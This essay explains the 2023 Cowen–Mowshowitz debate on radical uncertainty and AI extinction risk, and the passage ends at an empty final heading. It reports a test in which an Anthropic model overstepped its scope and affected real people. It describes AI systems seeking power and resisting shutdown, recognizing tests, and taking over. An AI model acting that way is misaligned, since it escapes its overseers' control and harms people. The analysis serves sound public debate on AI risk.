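# Zvi Mowshowitz's reply to Tyler Cowen on radical uncertainty and AI risk

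## Cowen's essay and Mowshowitz's reply

In late March 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed about existential risk from artificial intelligence in two blog posts written within three days of each other. Existential risk here means the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Cowen argued that because nobody can foresee where AI leads, extinction is one remote possibility among many and society should go ahead with AI. Mowshowitz shares most of Cowen's views on technology and economic growth but thought both conclusions were wrong. Their disagreement raises the general question of what people should do about a danger when nobody knows how to work out the odds.

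Cowen teaches at George Mason University, chairs its Mercatus Center, and has written the blog Marginal Revolution with Alex Tabarrok since 2003. Mowshowitz played the card game Magic: The Gathering professionally and is in its hall of fame. He has also worked at the trading firm Jane Street Capital and run a medical research company. He writes the blog Don't Worry About the Vase and posts the same pieces on LessWrong, the main forum of the rationalist community, a loose movement of people interested in reasoning well who were arguing about AI risk long before today's chatbots existed.

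Cowen published *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023) on Marginal Revolution on 27 March, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the strongest public language model. Mowshowitz recorded in *AI #5*, his roundup of that week's news, that the Future of Life Institute had just published an open letter asking for a moratorium on training anything more powerful, and that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best known of the extreme pessimists, had written in *Time* that the letter did not go far enough. Mowshowitz replied to Cowen between 27 and 30 March. The later date comes from Further or Alternatively's blog post *AI risks* (2023), which is dated 30 March and links to the reply, as well as to a criticism by the blogger Scott Alexander, a broadly favorable piece by the economics writer Noah Smith, and Cowen's answer to Alexander.

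### Cowen's argument

Cowen's argument has seven steps, though he wrote in a loose, conversational way and did not number them.

1. The stasis is ending. For his whole life, Cowen says, Americans have lived with two background conditions: their country dominated much of the world, which kept them physically safe, and no truly radical technological change took place. "Stasis" is his word for the two together. AI is about to end the second condition, and the first is under strain too, depending on how things go in Ukraine and Taiwan. Hardly anyone has had practice at living through such a period. Cowen suspects that most reactions to AI, cheerful or gloomy, are ways of coping with that.

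2. Nobody foresaw what earlier technologies of this size would do. The first people to have fire, the printing press or fossil fuels had no real idea of the consequences. Cowen allows that people can predict the short term, imperfectly. The medium and long term he thinks beyond everyone, including Yudkowsky and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He adds that these technologies were worth having all the same. The press helped bring about the scientific revolution, and it also had some part in the wars of religion and in spreading the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. Anyone redoing history, he says, would still take it "in a heartbeat".

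3. The right response to a forecast of doom is therefore "radical agnosticism". Cowen declines to argue with the forecasters on their own terms. Every specific scenario is "pretty unlikely", extinction included, and nobody should be much impressed that extinction can take its place in a long list of other remote possibilities.

4. Arguing at length makes people gloomier, whatever the truth is. Destroying is easier than creating, and a story of destruction is also easier to tell. Someone who reasons about the future from a blank slate will struggle to see how everything keeps hanging together, but will have no trouble picturing "boom!" Cowen's remedy is to let one's "inner Hayekian (Popperian?)" take over. Friedrich Hayek was the economist who stressed how little any central planner can know, and Karl Popper the philosopher who denied that anyone can predict the course of history.

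5. Staying put is not an option. Cowen raises the obvious objection himself: would you step into a plane if you were radically uncertain whether it could land safely? He answers that the stasis will end whatever anyone decides about AI, so people will face the uncertainty in any case. He would rather ask what they get for their trouble.

6. AI offers a good deal in return. Cowen expects immense benefits from making intelligence more freely available, and some help against other existential risks. He also thinks AI could extend American leadership "just a bit more", which matters a great deal to him. If America waits, he fears a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. He sees no hope of an international agreement at a time when governments cannot revive the World Trade Organization or stop the war in Ukraine.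 And he wonders what kind of civilization turns away from more intelligence, and whether one with so little confidence would last long anyway.

7. So society should take the plunge. In Cowen's view it already has, because a decentralized society is one that lets people try such things without first agreeing on where they lead.

Cowen draws two conclusions from the same ignorance. He thinks extinction is unlikely, based on the historical record and a distrust of long arguments. He also thinks society should press on, because of the end of the stasis, the benefits and the rivalry with China. A reader can accept either conclusion without the other. Someone who put the risk of extinction at one in three might still believe that China makes stopping pointless, while a reader who thought the risk very small might want to go slowly because of what would be lost.

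Cowen calls the risk "a distant possibility." In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander complained that this could mean 1% or 33%, and asked Cowen for a number. Cowen's whole argument starts from the premise that AI ranks with fire and the printing press, and he expects it to cause a great many bad disruptions, but more good ones. He doesn't treat alignment as an emergency, but he has funded some work on it through Emergent Ventures, his grant program. He supports this work because people work to improve every technology, and AI is another technology.

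The Free Press, an online news outlet, reprinted the essay in early May 2023, the week the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google and warned about where AI was heading. In the introduction, the editor called it the best essay on the subject so far and took its message to be that nobody can or will stop this technology. The reprint makes the same argument as the blog post, with slightly different wording. In the blog post, Cowen makes fun of people who argue over "the arguments on LessWrong from eleven years ago"; the reprint changes "LessWrong" to "a blog like LessWrong", presumably for readers who had never heard of it. The reprint also defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI so good that it is "indistinguishable from human intelligence". This is close to the usual meaning, an AI that matches or exceeds humans across most intellectual tasks, but it leaves out AI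 that is better than humans, and Mowshowitz is worried about AI that is much better.

### What "radical uncertainty" means

Cowen uses the phrase "radical uncertainty" without defining it. Economists usually trace the idea to Frank Knight, whose 1921 book *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* distinguished two situations that people treat as one in ordinary speech. In the first, which Knight called risk, nobody knows the outcome, but somebody knows the odds or can work them out from experience. In one of his examples, a champagne producer cannot tell which bottles will burst, but knows roughly what share will and can count the breakage as an ordinary business cost.

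Under uncertainty, in Knight's sense, there is no such share to go by. For example, a couple wondering what their newborn will do for a living at forty could look up how many forty-year-olds are nurses or electricians today. That would tell them little about the labor market in forty years, when some people will hold jobs that do not have names yet.

Radical uncertainty here means ignorance so deep that there is no agreed way to put probabilities on the outcomes, or even to list them. Cowen's plane is a slightly odd example, because airlines and insurers have decades of accident rates, which makes ordinary flying a very clear case of Knight's risk. The question only bears on radical uncertainty if the plane is something like an untested prototype of a kind nobody has flown before.

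Radical uncertainty describes what people know, and radical agnosticism is Cowen's advice about how to respond, which is to treat every specific scenario as pretty unlikely and to decline to argue over its details. The advice does not obviously follow from the uncertainty. "Pretty unlikely" is already a rough probability, and a person with no way to assign probabilities would seem to have no basis for calling a scenario unlikely.

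### Mowshowitz's reply

Mowshowitz recommended reading Cowen's essay in full, then quoted nearly all of it, a paragraph or so at a time, and responded under each piece. He added a conclusion to sort out the disagreements. The format leads to some repetition, and his main argument is in the middle of the post, in his response to Cowen's passage on radical agnosticism. In his roundup, he summarized Cowen's position in one sentence, saying that we should go ahead and build more advanced AI because of radical agnosticism, because disruption is coming anyway, and because of China. He described Alexander's response as less polite than his own, which is fair.

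Mowshowitz spends much of the reply agreeing with Cowen, and writes that his model of the world is remarkably close to Cowen's "in most ways in most contexts". He accepts that the printing press was good, along with nearly every other invention of the past 10,000 years. He goes further than Cowen in saying that most of the technologies society has suppressed or slowed down were good too. His short list of exceptions includes biological weapons and gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. He complains that Americans now stop one another from building houses and clean energy projects and from trying new medicines, and says that such obstruction almost always makes things worse. He wants more attention to economic growth, less regulation, and less worry about how the gains are distributed.

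Mowshowitz also agrees with Cowen about the AI of the day. He expected great things from GPT-4 and thought its direct risks fully acceptable, even with the new plug-ins that let it act on a user's email and other accounts. He feared whatever would come after it. He also grants that things cannot stay as they are, and says he had no hope of preventing GPT-5 and knew nobody who did.

Cowen and Mowshowitz disagree about what happens once AI passes some threshold of capability. Mowshowitz says he would almost always side with Cowen if the argument were about building a tool that was not intelligent. But he thinks sufficiently advanced AI would be more than a tool, because it would be a new source of intelligence, stronger and faster than human intelligence and able to copy itself. He therefore does not expect the good record of past inventions to continue. He considers catastrophe the natural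 default but not a certainty, and says he does not put its probability at 99%. He gives no more specific estimate, and Cowen's essay gives no probability of extinction either.

Mowshowitz closes with five disagreements:

1. How likely are the specific scenarios of sudden catastrophe, such as an AI that improves itself, seeks power and wins before anyone knows there is a contest? Mowshowitz rates them far higher than Cowen does.
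2. Setting those scenarios aside, are most of the remaining futures with very powerful AI good or bad for human beings? Mowshowitz expects most to be bad.
3. Can anyone make useful predictions beyond the short term? Mowshowitz says yes and takes Cowen to say no, a view he traces to Cowen's book *Stubborn Attachments*.
4. Is the race to build AI a fait accompli, because nobody can stop China or make a deal with it? Mowshowitz is not convinced.
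5. Have people really been living outside history, and will the end of the stasis be so disruptive that a substantial risk of ruin is worth running? Mowshowitz doubts both.

Mowshowitz believes in the scenarios of sudden catastrophe but says he does not rely on them to explain his worry. A reader who finds long-range prediction hopeless can reject them all, but Mowshowitz thinks that reader must still give some reason to expect most of the remaining futures to turn out well for us.

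## Does deep uncertainty make extinction unlikely?

Cowen argues that because nobody can foresee where AI leads, extinction is a distant possibility. Mowshowitz rejects the premise because he thinks people can foresee some things about a distant future without knowing the details. He also rejects the inference because he thinks a person who truly knew nothing should expect the worst. His case for limited foresight is fairly good, but his argument from total ignorance has the same flaw as Cowen's.

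### Broad predictions and detailed ones

Mowshowitz starts by asking what Cowen would count as a good prediction. He thinks somebody tending the first fires could not have foreseen steel, but might have guessed that humans would harness more of nature, multiply, dominate the Earth and destroy much of what other animals value. He cites the Greek myth of Prometheus, who gave humans fire. In the version he learned, the gods had forbidden this because fire would let humans keep improving their abilities and eventually displace the gods, as the gods had displaced the Titans. Mowshowitz thinks an observer early in the Industrial Revolution could likewise have predicted that whoever mastered industry would soon dominate the globe.

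His last example is economist Robin Hanson's "grabby aliens", civilizations that spread quickly and take over whatever they reach. If they arrived tomorrow and did not care about us, Mowshowitz says, we would all be dead, and we could predict this without knowing how their weapons worked.

The logic is sound, because a broad outcome is at least as probable as any one of the detailed stories that end in it. Someone who cannot predict the noon temperature in Chicago on a given day ten years from now can still be confident that July will be warmer than January. So even if Cowen is right that every specific scenario is unlikely, extinction could still be likely, because a great many scenarios end in it.

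Mowshowitz's historical evidence is weaker. He guesses that many people in 1440 made good broad predictions about the printing press, but he doesn't name any. The Greeks told the story of Prometheus after humans had used fire for hundreds of thousands of years, so they were explaining the past. Anyone can find a broad description that fits past events. A fair test would collect the broad predictions that people made at the time, including the failures. One reader of Mowshowitz's blog gave the example of mid-20th-century computer scientists, many of whom wrongly thought the AI methods of their day could plausibly lead to superintelligence. The example doesn't refute Mowshowitz, because his claim is about what happens if somebody does build such a system, but it is a reason for some caution.

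Another reader gave probably the best reply to Cowen on this point. Engineers can predict that a certain reactor design might melt down, even though nobody can predict what nuclear power will do to society over a century. Cowen's examples, such as the wars of religion, are all long-run social effects. An AI system that kills people because it does not do what its builders intended would be more like the meltdown.

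### Mowshowitz's default argument

Mowshowitz then makes a broad prediction of his own. He needs only a few short paragraphs for it, and it has roughly five steps:

1. People build systems that are more intelligent than humans, run faster and can copy themselves.
2. Somebody, at some point, gives one of these systems a goal, and quite often an ambitious and open-ended one.
3. For almost any goal like that, the most reliable way to achieve it is to take control of the future, if the system is able to.
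4. The system is able to, because anything that much smarter and faster, and that easy to copy, is much more powerful than we are.
5. Unless something goes very right, the system then wipes out everything we value.

The prediction about intelligence looks better now than it did in 2023. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported results from METR, which tests what AI models can do. METR measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, in hours of skilled human work. That length was about one hour in March 2025 and as much as 27 hours by November 2026, and it is doubling about every 3.6 months. Most of the tasks involve software, though, and outwitting humanity would take far more than the ability to do a day's worth of good programming.

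Hardly anyone would now dispute that people will give these systems goals. In 2023, Mowshowitz noted that people were already turning GPT into an agent, and AI companies now sell agents as ordinary products.

There is also some evidence about how agents pursue goals. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organizations. A narrow goal was enough to lead it to take actions nobody had approved. This is a very small version of what Mowshowitz predicts, and the model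 did not take control of anything important.

Readers argued most about whether intelligence brings power. Some pointed out that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but could not get rid of them, and that dolphins have not wiped out shrimp. Others answered that what matters is crossing a threshold, which humans have crossed and dolphins haven't. That may be right, but it leaves humans as the only evidence.

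The final step, from control to the loss of everything we value, depends on the system's goals. Humans control most of the Earth and have not exterminated most other species, partly because we like some of them and partly because we have no reason to bother. Mowshowitz believes that keeping humans alive and in charge would be extremely difficult, but he says the detailed reasons are beyond the scope of his post. That leaves a large gap in his argument, which probably depends on this step more than any other.

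Even a short argument becomes less likely to hold with each uncertain step. If a reader gives each of the five steps an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At 90% a step it is 59%, and at 50% it is only 3%. Mowshowitz writes as if each step were nearly certain ("So the system will do that"), though he does not go as high as 99% overall.

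### One scenario or many

Mowshowitz would probably object to this multiplication because he does not think rejecting a step makes us safe. He calls the danger robust, meaning that most of the details could change and the result would still be bad.

His specific scenarios of sudden catastrophe draw on several ideas. One is that an AI improves itself. Another is instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals will all seek money and power and try to stay switched on, because these things are useful for almost any goal. A third is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, including a stupid one. A fourth is the "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in an AI's abilities after which it no longer behaves well.

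His wider worry does not depend on those scenarios. He thinks the Earth suits humans because human intelligence has shaped it for human purposes, with no other intelligence working against us. Once something else shapes it, he sees no reason for the results to keep suiting us. He gives the same answer to Cowen's complaint that stories of destruction are easier to tell than stories of creation. People have mostly created more than they destroyed, he says, because humans were the only strong intelligence involved and their tools had no intelligence of their own. He says he almost never hears anyone argue that we are probably doomed because the future is complicated and destruction is simple.

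The many bad futures Mowshowitz describes are not independent. In one, an AI seizes power overnight. In another, people gradually hand over companies and governments to AI systems. Both go badly because the systems end up in control and do not share our values. His conclusion holds under many changes in the details, but it would fail if developers learned to give AI systems good values reliably, because most of the bad futures would disappear together.

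### Counting the possibilities

Mowshowitz also argues that Cowen's agnosticism, if taken seriously, implies that we should expect a future without value. If we really know nothing about the future, he says, we should consider all the possible arrangements of matter, or all the possible minds and the things they might value. Nearly all of them contain nothing we would care about.

Cowen's remark that all the possibilities are distant and Mowshowitz's reply both seem to use the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities you cannot tell apart should get equal probability. If there are *n* possibilities and *m* of them end in extinction, the probability of extinction is *m*/*n*. But that probability depends on how you list the possibilities.

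| How someone divides up the future | Extinction's share of the list | Probability of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 named futures, one of which is extinction | 1 of 100 | 1% |
| The same futures, with extinction split into 50 ways of dying | 50 of 149 | about 34% |
| Humans survive, or they do not | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| Every possible arrangement of matter | nearly all | nearly 100% |

The probabilities in this table differ because of how possible outcomes are counted, not because of any new information about AI. Cowen gets a low probability of extinction by treating it as one outcome in a long list, while Mowshowitz gets a high one by counting arrangements of matter, almost none of which contain living people.

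Scott Alexander's answer has the same problem. He wrote on Astral Codex Ten that a person who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%, using the nonsense question "are bloxors greeblic?" as his example. But humans could go extinct, survive and stay in charge, or survive but lose control, and only one of these can happen. A person who is totally uncertain about each outcome and follows the rule gives all three 50%. That adds up to 150%, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes cannot add up to more than 100%.

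Alexander also says that anyone who gives a number other than 50% has to make a specific case for it. That seems right, except that 50% needs a case too. He puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33%. He says he reached that estimate by thinking about the question a lot; it does not come from the rule.

Mowshowitz objected that nobody can call every future equally distant while dividing futures up arbitrarily, and added that "none of this is probability." But his own argument, which counts arrangements of matter, is arbitrary too. He introduced it with an "if," and it works as a warning that Cowen's agnosticism gives Cowen no comfort, but it gives nobody a reason to expect extinction.

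### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Alexander calls Cowen's mistake the "safe uncertainty fallacy", reasoning that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. He said he had trouble working out the strong version of Cowen's case, and he tried three versions.

Perhaps Cowen means that things very rarely kill humanity, so we should assume a low risk until somebody gives us a strong reason not to. Alexander asks the reader to imagine that astronomers have spotted an alien starship, a hundred miles long, heading for Earth. We would have no idea what would happen, but no sensible person would conclude that we were safe. We have no record of what alien starships usually do, or of what AI smarter than people usually does.

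Someone could estimate the risk from a similar record, but there is more than one to choose from. Humans have made perhaps a hundred major inventions since agriculture and none of them killed everybody, which suggests a risk of about 0%. Alexander counters that a more intelligent species has succeeded an earlier one about a dozen times in human evolution and wiped it out every time, which suggests about 100%. His count is rough, since an ancestor that slowly evolved into another species was not exactly wiped out by it. It still supports his point that Cowen needs an argument for preferring one record to another.

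Cowen may instead mean that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes. The aliens could be scientists, missionaries, or traders who want to buy some uranium and leave. If every outcome counted equally, anyone could get the risk below half a percent by adding to the list. Alexander objects that the outcomes are not equally likely or equally specific. Aliens whose religion obliges them to hand out gingerbread cookies should count for less than aliens who want to study us.

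The last version is that we should assume anything unproven has no chance of happening. Alexander compares this to the start of the coronavirus outbreak in Wuhan, when doctors told people there was no evidence that the virus could spread between humans. Nobody had done a study at that point, and the virus did turn out to spread that way.

Cowen seems to commit the fallacy, or something very close to it. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, the Free Press version of the essay, Cowen (2023) calls extinction a distant possibility "just like every other future you might be trying to imagine," which treats it as one item on a long list. However, he never says that everything will be fine, and he expects many bad disruptions. He also does not ask for proof in this essay, though he later challenged the worriers to publish a formal model.

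The rest of Cowen's essay is somewhat stronger. His point about fire and the printing press is a real argument, but it relies on the good track record of past technologies and has very little to do with uncertainty. His warning that long arguments make people gloomy is a reason to give the pessimists' conclusions less weight, but not a reason to believe the opposite. Cowen also predicts that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad, which sounds like the kind of forecast he says nobody can make. A defender could drop the passage about distant possibilities and rely on the track record alone. They would then have to explain why AI is comparable to the printing press, and Mowshowitz's main claim is that it isn't.

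### Two objections to Mowshowitz

One LessWrong reader pointed out that radical uncertainty about how safe AI is should make optimists more pessimistic and extreme pessimists such as Yudkowsky more optimistic. The table above has no neutral number for everyone to move to, but this is still a good objection to anyone who is nearly sure of doom because of a chain of reasoning. To be 99% sure of a conclusion that depends on five steps, a person has to be about 99.8% sure of each. Mowshowitz's estimate is not that high, so the objection applies less to him than to Yudkowsky, though it does count against the confident way he writes.

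The other objection is that developers don't pick an AI's mind at random. Nearly every possible arrangement of bricks is a heap, but builders still build houses. Developers train a language model on a huge amount of human writing and then adjust it toward the behavior they want. Mowshowitz nearly makes this objection himself. He grants that the world humans made has some of what the Greek gods would have valued, which he explains by saying that humans made up the gods. By the same reasoning, a system that people build from human writing might share some human values.

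One reader, who put the chance of doom between 0.1% and 10%, argued that a model has no incentive to learn deception when developers choose all its training data. Another replied that much of the future progress would come from letting models practice on open-ended problems, where developers have less control over what the models learn. Developers have since come to rely heavily on such training.

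Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a more careful case that training does not produce random minds. Anthropic concludes that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It bases this on experience with earlier models, adversarially designed training processes, how it trained the current models, and direct tests of them. It rates each of these as making hidden misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely," so the stronger conclusion depends on combining them. It also admits that a model's abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as it gets larger, and that models may recognize tests more often than its staff believe. Mowshowitz expected something like this in 2023, when he wrote that safety measures would stop working "at exactly the worst possible time." If he is right, good results from today's models are weak evidence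 about much stronger ones.

### Evidence about the risk

Most AI researchers do not regard the danger as remote. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted the field to give safety research a higher priority. Alexander was arguing that the warnings are not a marketing trick by AI companies, but the survey is also relevant to Cowen's "distant possibility" claim.

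They do not show that the researchers are right. Knowing how to train a model does not necessarily mean knowing what AI will do to the world, and Cowen could say that these researchers know as little about that as everybody else. The best-known experts disagree. Alexander reports that Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 50%, and that Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, puts it at about 80%. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, says he is not worried. This is roughly the range of views one would expect if there were no agreed way to work out the odds.

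Outside evaluators have had more success with the smaller question of how dangerous current models are. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), evaluators spent a month early in the year assessing the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) checked the company's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

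Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do that much harm. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

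Cowen could accept all of this, since he allows that people can predict the short term, but it fits Mowshowitz's position better because his fear was about later models. If the models are safe mostly because they are weak, that reassurance will not last long at the pace Kinniment and colleagues measured. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), evaluators looked at the danger that AI will speed up AI research itself. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

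## Does deep uncertainty favor pressing on?

Cowen could be wrong about probability and still be right about what to do. If somebody is going to build powerful AI whatever America decides, a country that refuses to take part gives up the benefits and keeps most of the danger. This practical argument is the stronger half of his essay, and it does not depend on the safe uncertainty fallacy. But it holds only if nobody can do much to slow AI down and China will build it if America does not.

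### The airplane

Cowen answers the question about boarding the plane by saying that the stasis is ending anyway and that people who do nothing will quite possibly get nothing in return. Mowshowitz takes the plane more literally. He would not board it under radical uncertainty, or even if he were 90% confident that it would land. If somebody told him he would have to fly eventually, he would work on the technology and build a different plane. If somebody told him that everyone on Earth would have to board some plane one day and might as well go now, he would work on airplane safety.

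This is a good answer, because the end of the stasis does not determine how fast people should build AI, or what kind. But waiting helps only if people use the time well. If researchers can learn how to make advanced AI safe only by studying advanced AI, they might learn little during a long delay at today's level.

Mowshowitz also doubts that the stasis was as complete as Cowen claims. In his lifetime, people went from rotary phones and almost no computers to spending most of the day online. He thinks daily life changed faster in March 2020 than ever before, and he counts Covid as living in history, nearly all of it bad. He asked GPT-4 for a historical match, and its output listed the Black Death, the Industrial Revolution and the Second World War, with the caveat that they fell short. He gives American power little credit for his physical safety, since people in many other countries are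 just as safe.

GPT-4 is a poor authority on this, and August 1914, when European governments called up millions of men within weeks, looks like a fair comparison. But even if Cowen is right about the long calm, it does little to support his argument. If hardly anyone is ready for rapid change, that seems like a reason to make the change more gradually, unless that isn't possible.

Cowen also asks what kind of civilization turns away from more intelligence. Mowshowitz replies, "The kind of civilization that wants to survive." He does not want a society so confident that it kills itself because stopping would look timid. He would support a proposal to make people or their children smarter, but he objects to building powerful alien minds that nobody knows how to control.

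Cowen's worry is reasonable, and Mowshowitz shares it when he complains about blocked housing and medicines. But confidence doesn't help anyone tell a good gamble from a bad one. A confident government could fund gain-of-function research as easily as vaccines. In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and few people think they did so because they had lost confidence.

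### The race with China

Cowen's claim about China matters more. Mowshowitz lists it as his fourth disagreement and is scornful at first, comparing the race to monkeys competing for a banana. He says people have warned about this kind of thinking for decades.

Mowshowitz's more careful reply is that a race does not make AI safer. Someone who thinks America must build it first should still give an honest estimate of the risk. As an illustration, he supposes a 50% chance that humanity dies if America builds AGI quickly and a 75% chance if China builds it, though he says he does not endorse these numbers at all. He also concedes that there may be no way out of the race, in which case perhaps we should "with heavy hearts do the most dangerous thing that has ever been done."

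His two numbers cannot settle the matter, because they leave out the case where both countries hold back. Neither he nor Cowen gives a figure for that, so assume 20%, purely for illustration. It has to cover AI that arrives later and more carefully, plus any disasters that earlier AI would have prevented. Let *q* be the probability that China builds AGI even though America holds back. Then:

- Risk if America races = 0.50
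- Risk if America holds back = 0.75*q* + 0.20(1 − *q*) = 0.20 + 0.55*q*

Racing is safer only if 0.20 + 0.55*q* is more than 0.50, so *q* must be above about 55%. Mowshowitz does not make this calculation, and every input is invented, but it helps show which assumptions matter.

| Risk if America builds first | Risk if China builds | Risk if both hold back | Racing is safer if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
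| 50% | 75% | 20% | 55% |
| 50% | 75% | 5% | 64% |
| 50% | 75% | 40% | 29% |
| 50% | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% | 20% | never |
| 30% | 75% | 20% | 18% |

If Chinese AI would be only slightly more dangerous than American AI, a person can be fairly sure that China will press on and still have no case for racing. But people care about more than extinction. Mowshowitz also imagines that the risk of extinction is 50% whoever builds the AI, but that the survivors of a Chinese victory live under a totalitarian government. If that future is worth nothing, racing is the better choice once *q* passes about 38%. If it is worth half as much as a free one, the threshold is about 55% again.

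The calculation treats *q* as fixed, which it isn't. China would probably hurry if it saw America hurrying, and an agreement would lower *q*. Mowshowitz makes roughly this point when he says assuming a deal is impossible will make the race faster and less safe. Racing could also raise the 50%, because companies in a hurry skip tests.

Cowen was less gloomy about cooperation in 2018. In Conversations with Tyler's *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments (BONUS)* (2018), he said that cooperation on nuclear weapons was highly imperfect but that it was remarkable how much there was, such as the joint effort to deal with loose weapons as the Soviet Union collapsed. AI is probably harder to police, since a missile silo is easier to find than a training run. Mowshowitz admits that nobody has even a partial solution to the coordination problem, but nobody has a solution to alignment either,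 so he argues that difficulty alone is no reason to give up on one and bet everything on the other.

### Cowen's own rule for acting under ignorance

Cowen discussed decisions like this in a 2006 philosophy paper, *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism*. He was answering critics who say that we cannot judge actions by their consequences because we don't know what most of the consequences will be. He accepts that our ignorance is enormous. A driver who stops at a yellow light delays other people slightly, which changes when they conceive children and therefore which children are born, and one of those children might be another Hitler.

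The philosopher James Lenman, one of the critics, imagined commanders choosing between two beaches for the D-Day landings. One beach is probably much better for winning the war, but they have no idea which. They know only that a dog will break its leg if they land at the first. Lenman thinks the dog's injury matters far too little to decide where they should land.

Cowen explains this intuition with his Principle of Roughness. When two options are only roughly equal, a small improvement to one may not make it the better choice. Discovering another two-minute piano piece by Beethoven would not settle whether he was greater than Mozart, but discovering fifty more symphonies as good as the Fifth probably would. Similarly, if landing at one beach would kill a hundred civilians, the commanders should choose the other, however little they know about everything else.

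Cowen's main example is a suicide bomber with a nuclear device in midtown Manhattan. Stopping the bomber will change who is born and might eventually lead to something terrible, but Cowen says we should still stop the bomber, or at least try to make the explosion less likely. For readers who aren't convinced, he raises the stakes to an attack on the whole United States, then Western civilization, then the world. He calls his view "big event consequentialism," which means paying special attention to consequences that are very good or very bad.

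Human extinction should pass this test more easily than almost anything else. Cowen's best defense is probably that everyone knows what a nuclear bomb does, whereas nobody can foresee extinction by AI. But he also argues in the paper that a slight idea about a major consequence is enough to act on. If the only difference the commanders know of between two beaches is that one would be better in an unlikely windstorm, they should land there. He says that people can be more or less uncertain even when they cannot assign probabilities. Having no idea about a birthday surprise, for example, is different from having no idea about life on other planets. By this reasoning, a modest reason to think slowing down would prevent extinction should count for a lot, unless there is a comparably large reason not to slow down.

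Cowen wants people to be firm about important ends and tentative about the means, like a gambler who bets on the favored number at a slightly crooked roulette wheel and expects to lose most of the time. Slowing AI development and pressing ahead with it are both means. Slowing down could fail or give China the lead, but Cowen recommends pressing ahead with much more confidence than his own advice seems to allow.

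### Growth and the end of the world

Mowshowitz sees Cowen's essay as an application of Cowen's 2018 book, *Stubborn Attachments*, to AI. The free-market American Institute for Economic Research notes in its review that the book is partly based on the 2006 paper. According to the Cato Institute's review, Cowen wants society to maximize sustainable economic growth, within limits set by human rights, and to choose growth when in doubt. Growth matters so much to him because it compounds and because he thinks people in the distant future matter as much as people today. In *The Case for the Longer Term*, Cowen calculates that if the American economy had grown one percentage point a year more slowly between 1870 and 1990, Americans in 1990 would have had the living standards of Mexico.

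Cowen specifies "sustainable" growth, so his argument doesn't imply building AI as fast as possible, though a reader could easily take it that way. When Rob Wiblin interviewed him in 2018 and asked why he focused on raising growth rather than making sure it never fell to zero, Cowen replied that if it goes to zero "you're knocked out of the box." He had cut a lot of material on existential risk from earlier drafts because other books covered it, but he said he had never repudiated any of it.

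On Conversations with Tyler, Cowen also discussed genetic engineering, which he thought might prove more important than nuclear weapons. Since civilization was doing reasonably well by historical standards, he said, "probably we should be more worried than cheering." Mowshowitz could have made the same argument about AI. Cowen also gave at least a 10% chance that humanity would fall back to a much poorer and quite destructive stage within a thousand years.

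Cowen's fatalism of 2023 was already evident in 2018. He expected people to do whatever they became able to do, and he did not trust regulators to keep out the bad versions. He said we can't "slam the brakes on the car" because it would go off the cliff. For nuclear weapons, he recommended better warning systems and safer second-strike forces (weapons that would survive a first attack), which is fairly close to working on airplane safety.

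Cowen made one exception to his long-term case for growth. He said it no longer applies if civilization is likely to end quite soon, because there is then no long future for growth to improve. So anyone who shares Mowshowitz's view of the danger can reject the appeal to growth on Cowen's own terms. Cowen declines to argue about whether that view is right.

Some people would prefer a more cautious rule called maximin, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It can be used under radical uncertainty because it requires no probabilities. But extinction is the worst case whether America races or holds back, so maximin ranks the two options equally. If someone applies maximin to Mowshowitz's risk figures instead, the worst-case risk is 50% for racing and 75% for holding back, so the rule favors racing. Maximin would also keep people off ordinary planes, because any plane might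 crash.

Cowen dislikes maximin for a different reason. The philosopher John Rawls used a version of it to argue for arranging society around its worst-off members. Cowen objects that this made Rawls suspicious of economic growth, because saving for the future makes the first generation poorer. Mowshowitz does not rely on maximin either. He accepts the risks of GPT-4 but would refuse to board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing, which only makes sense if the odds matter.

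### A crash program for alignment

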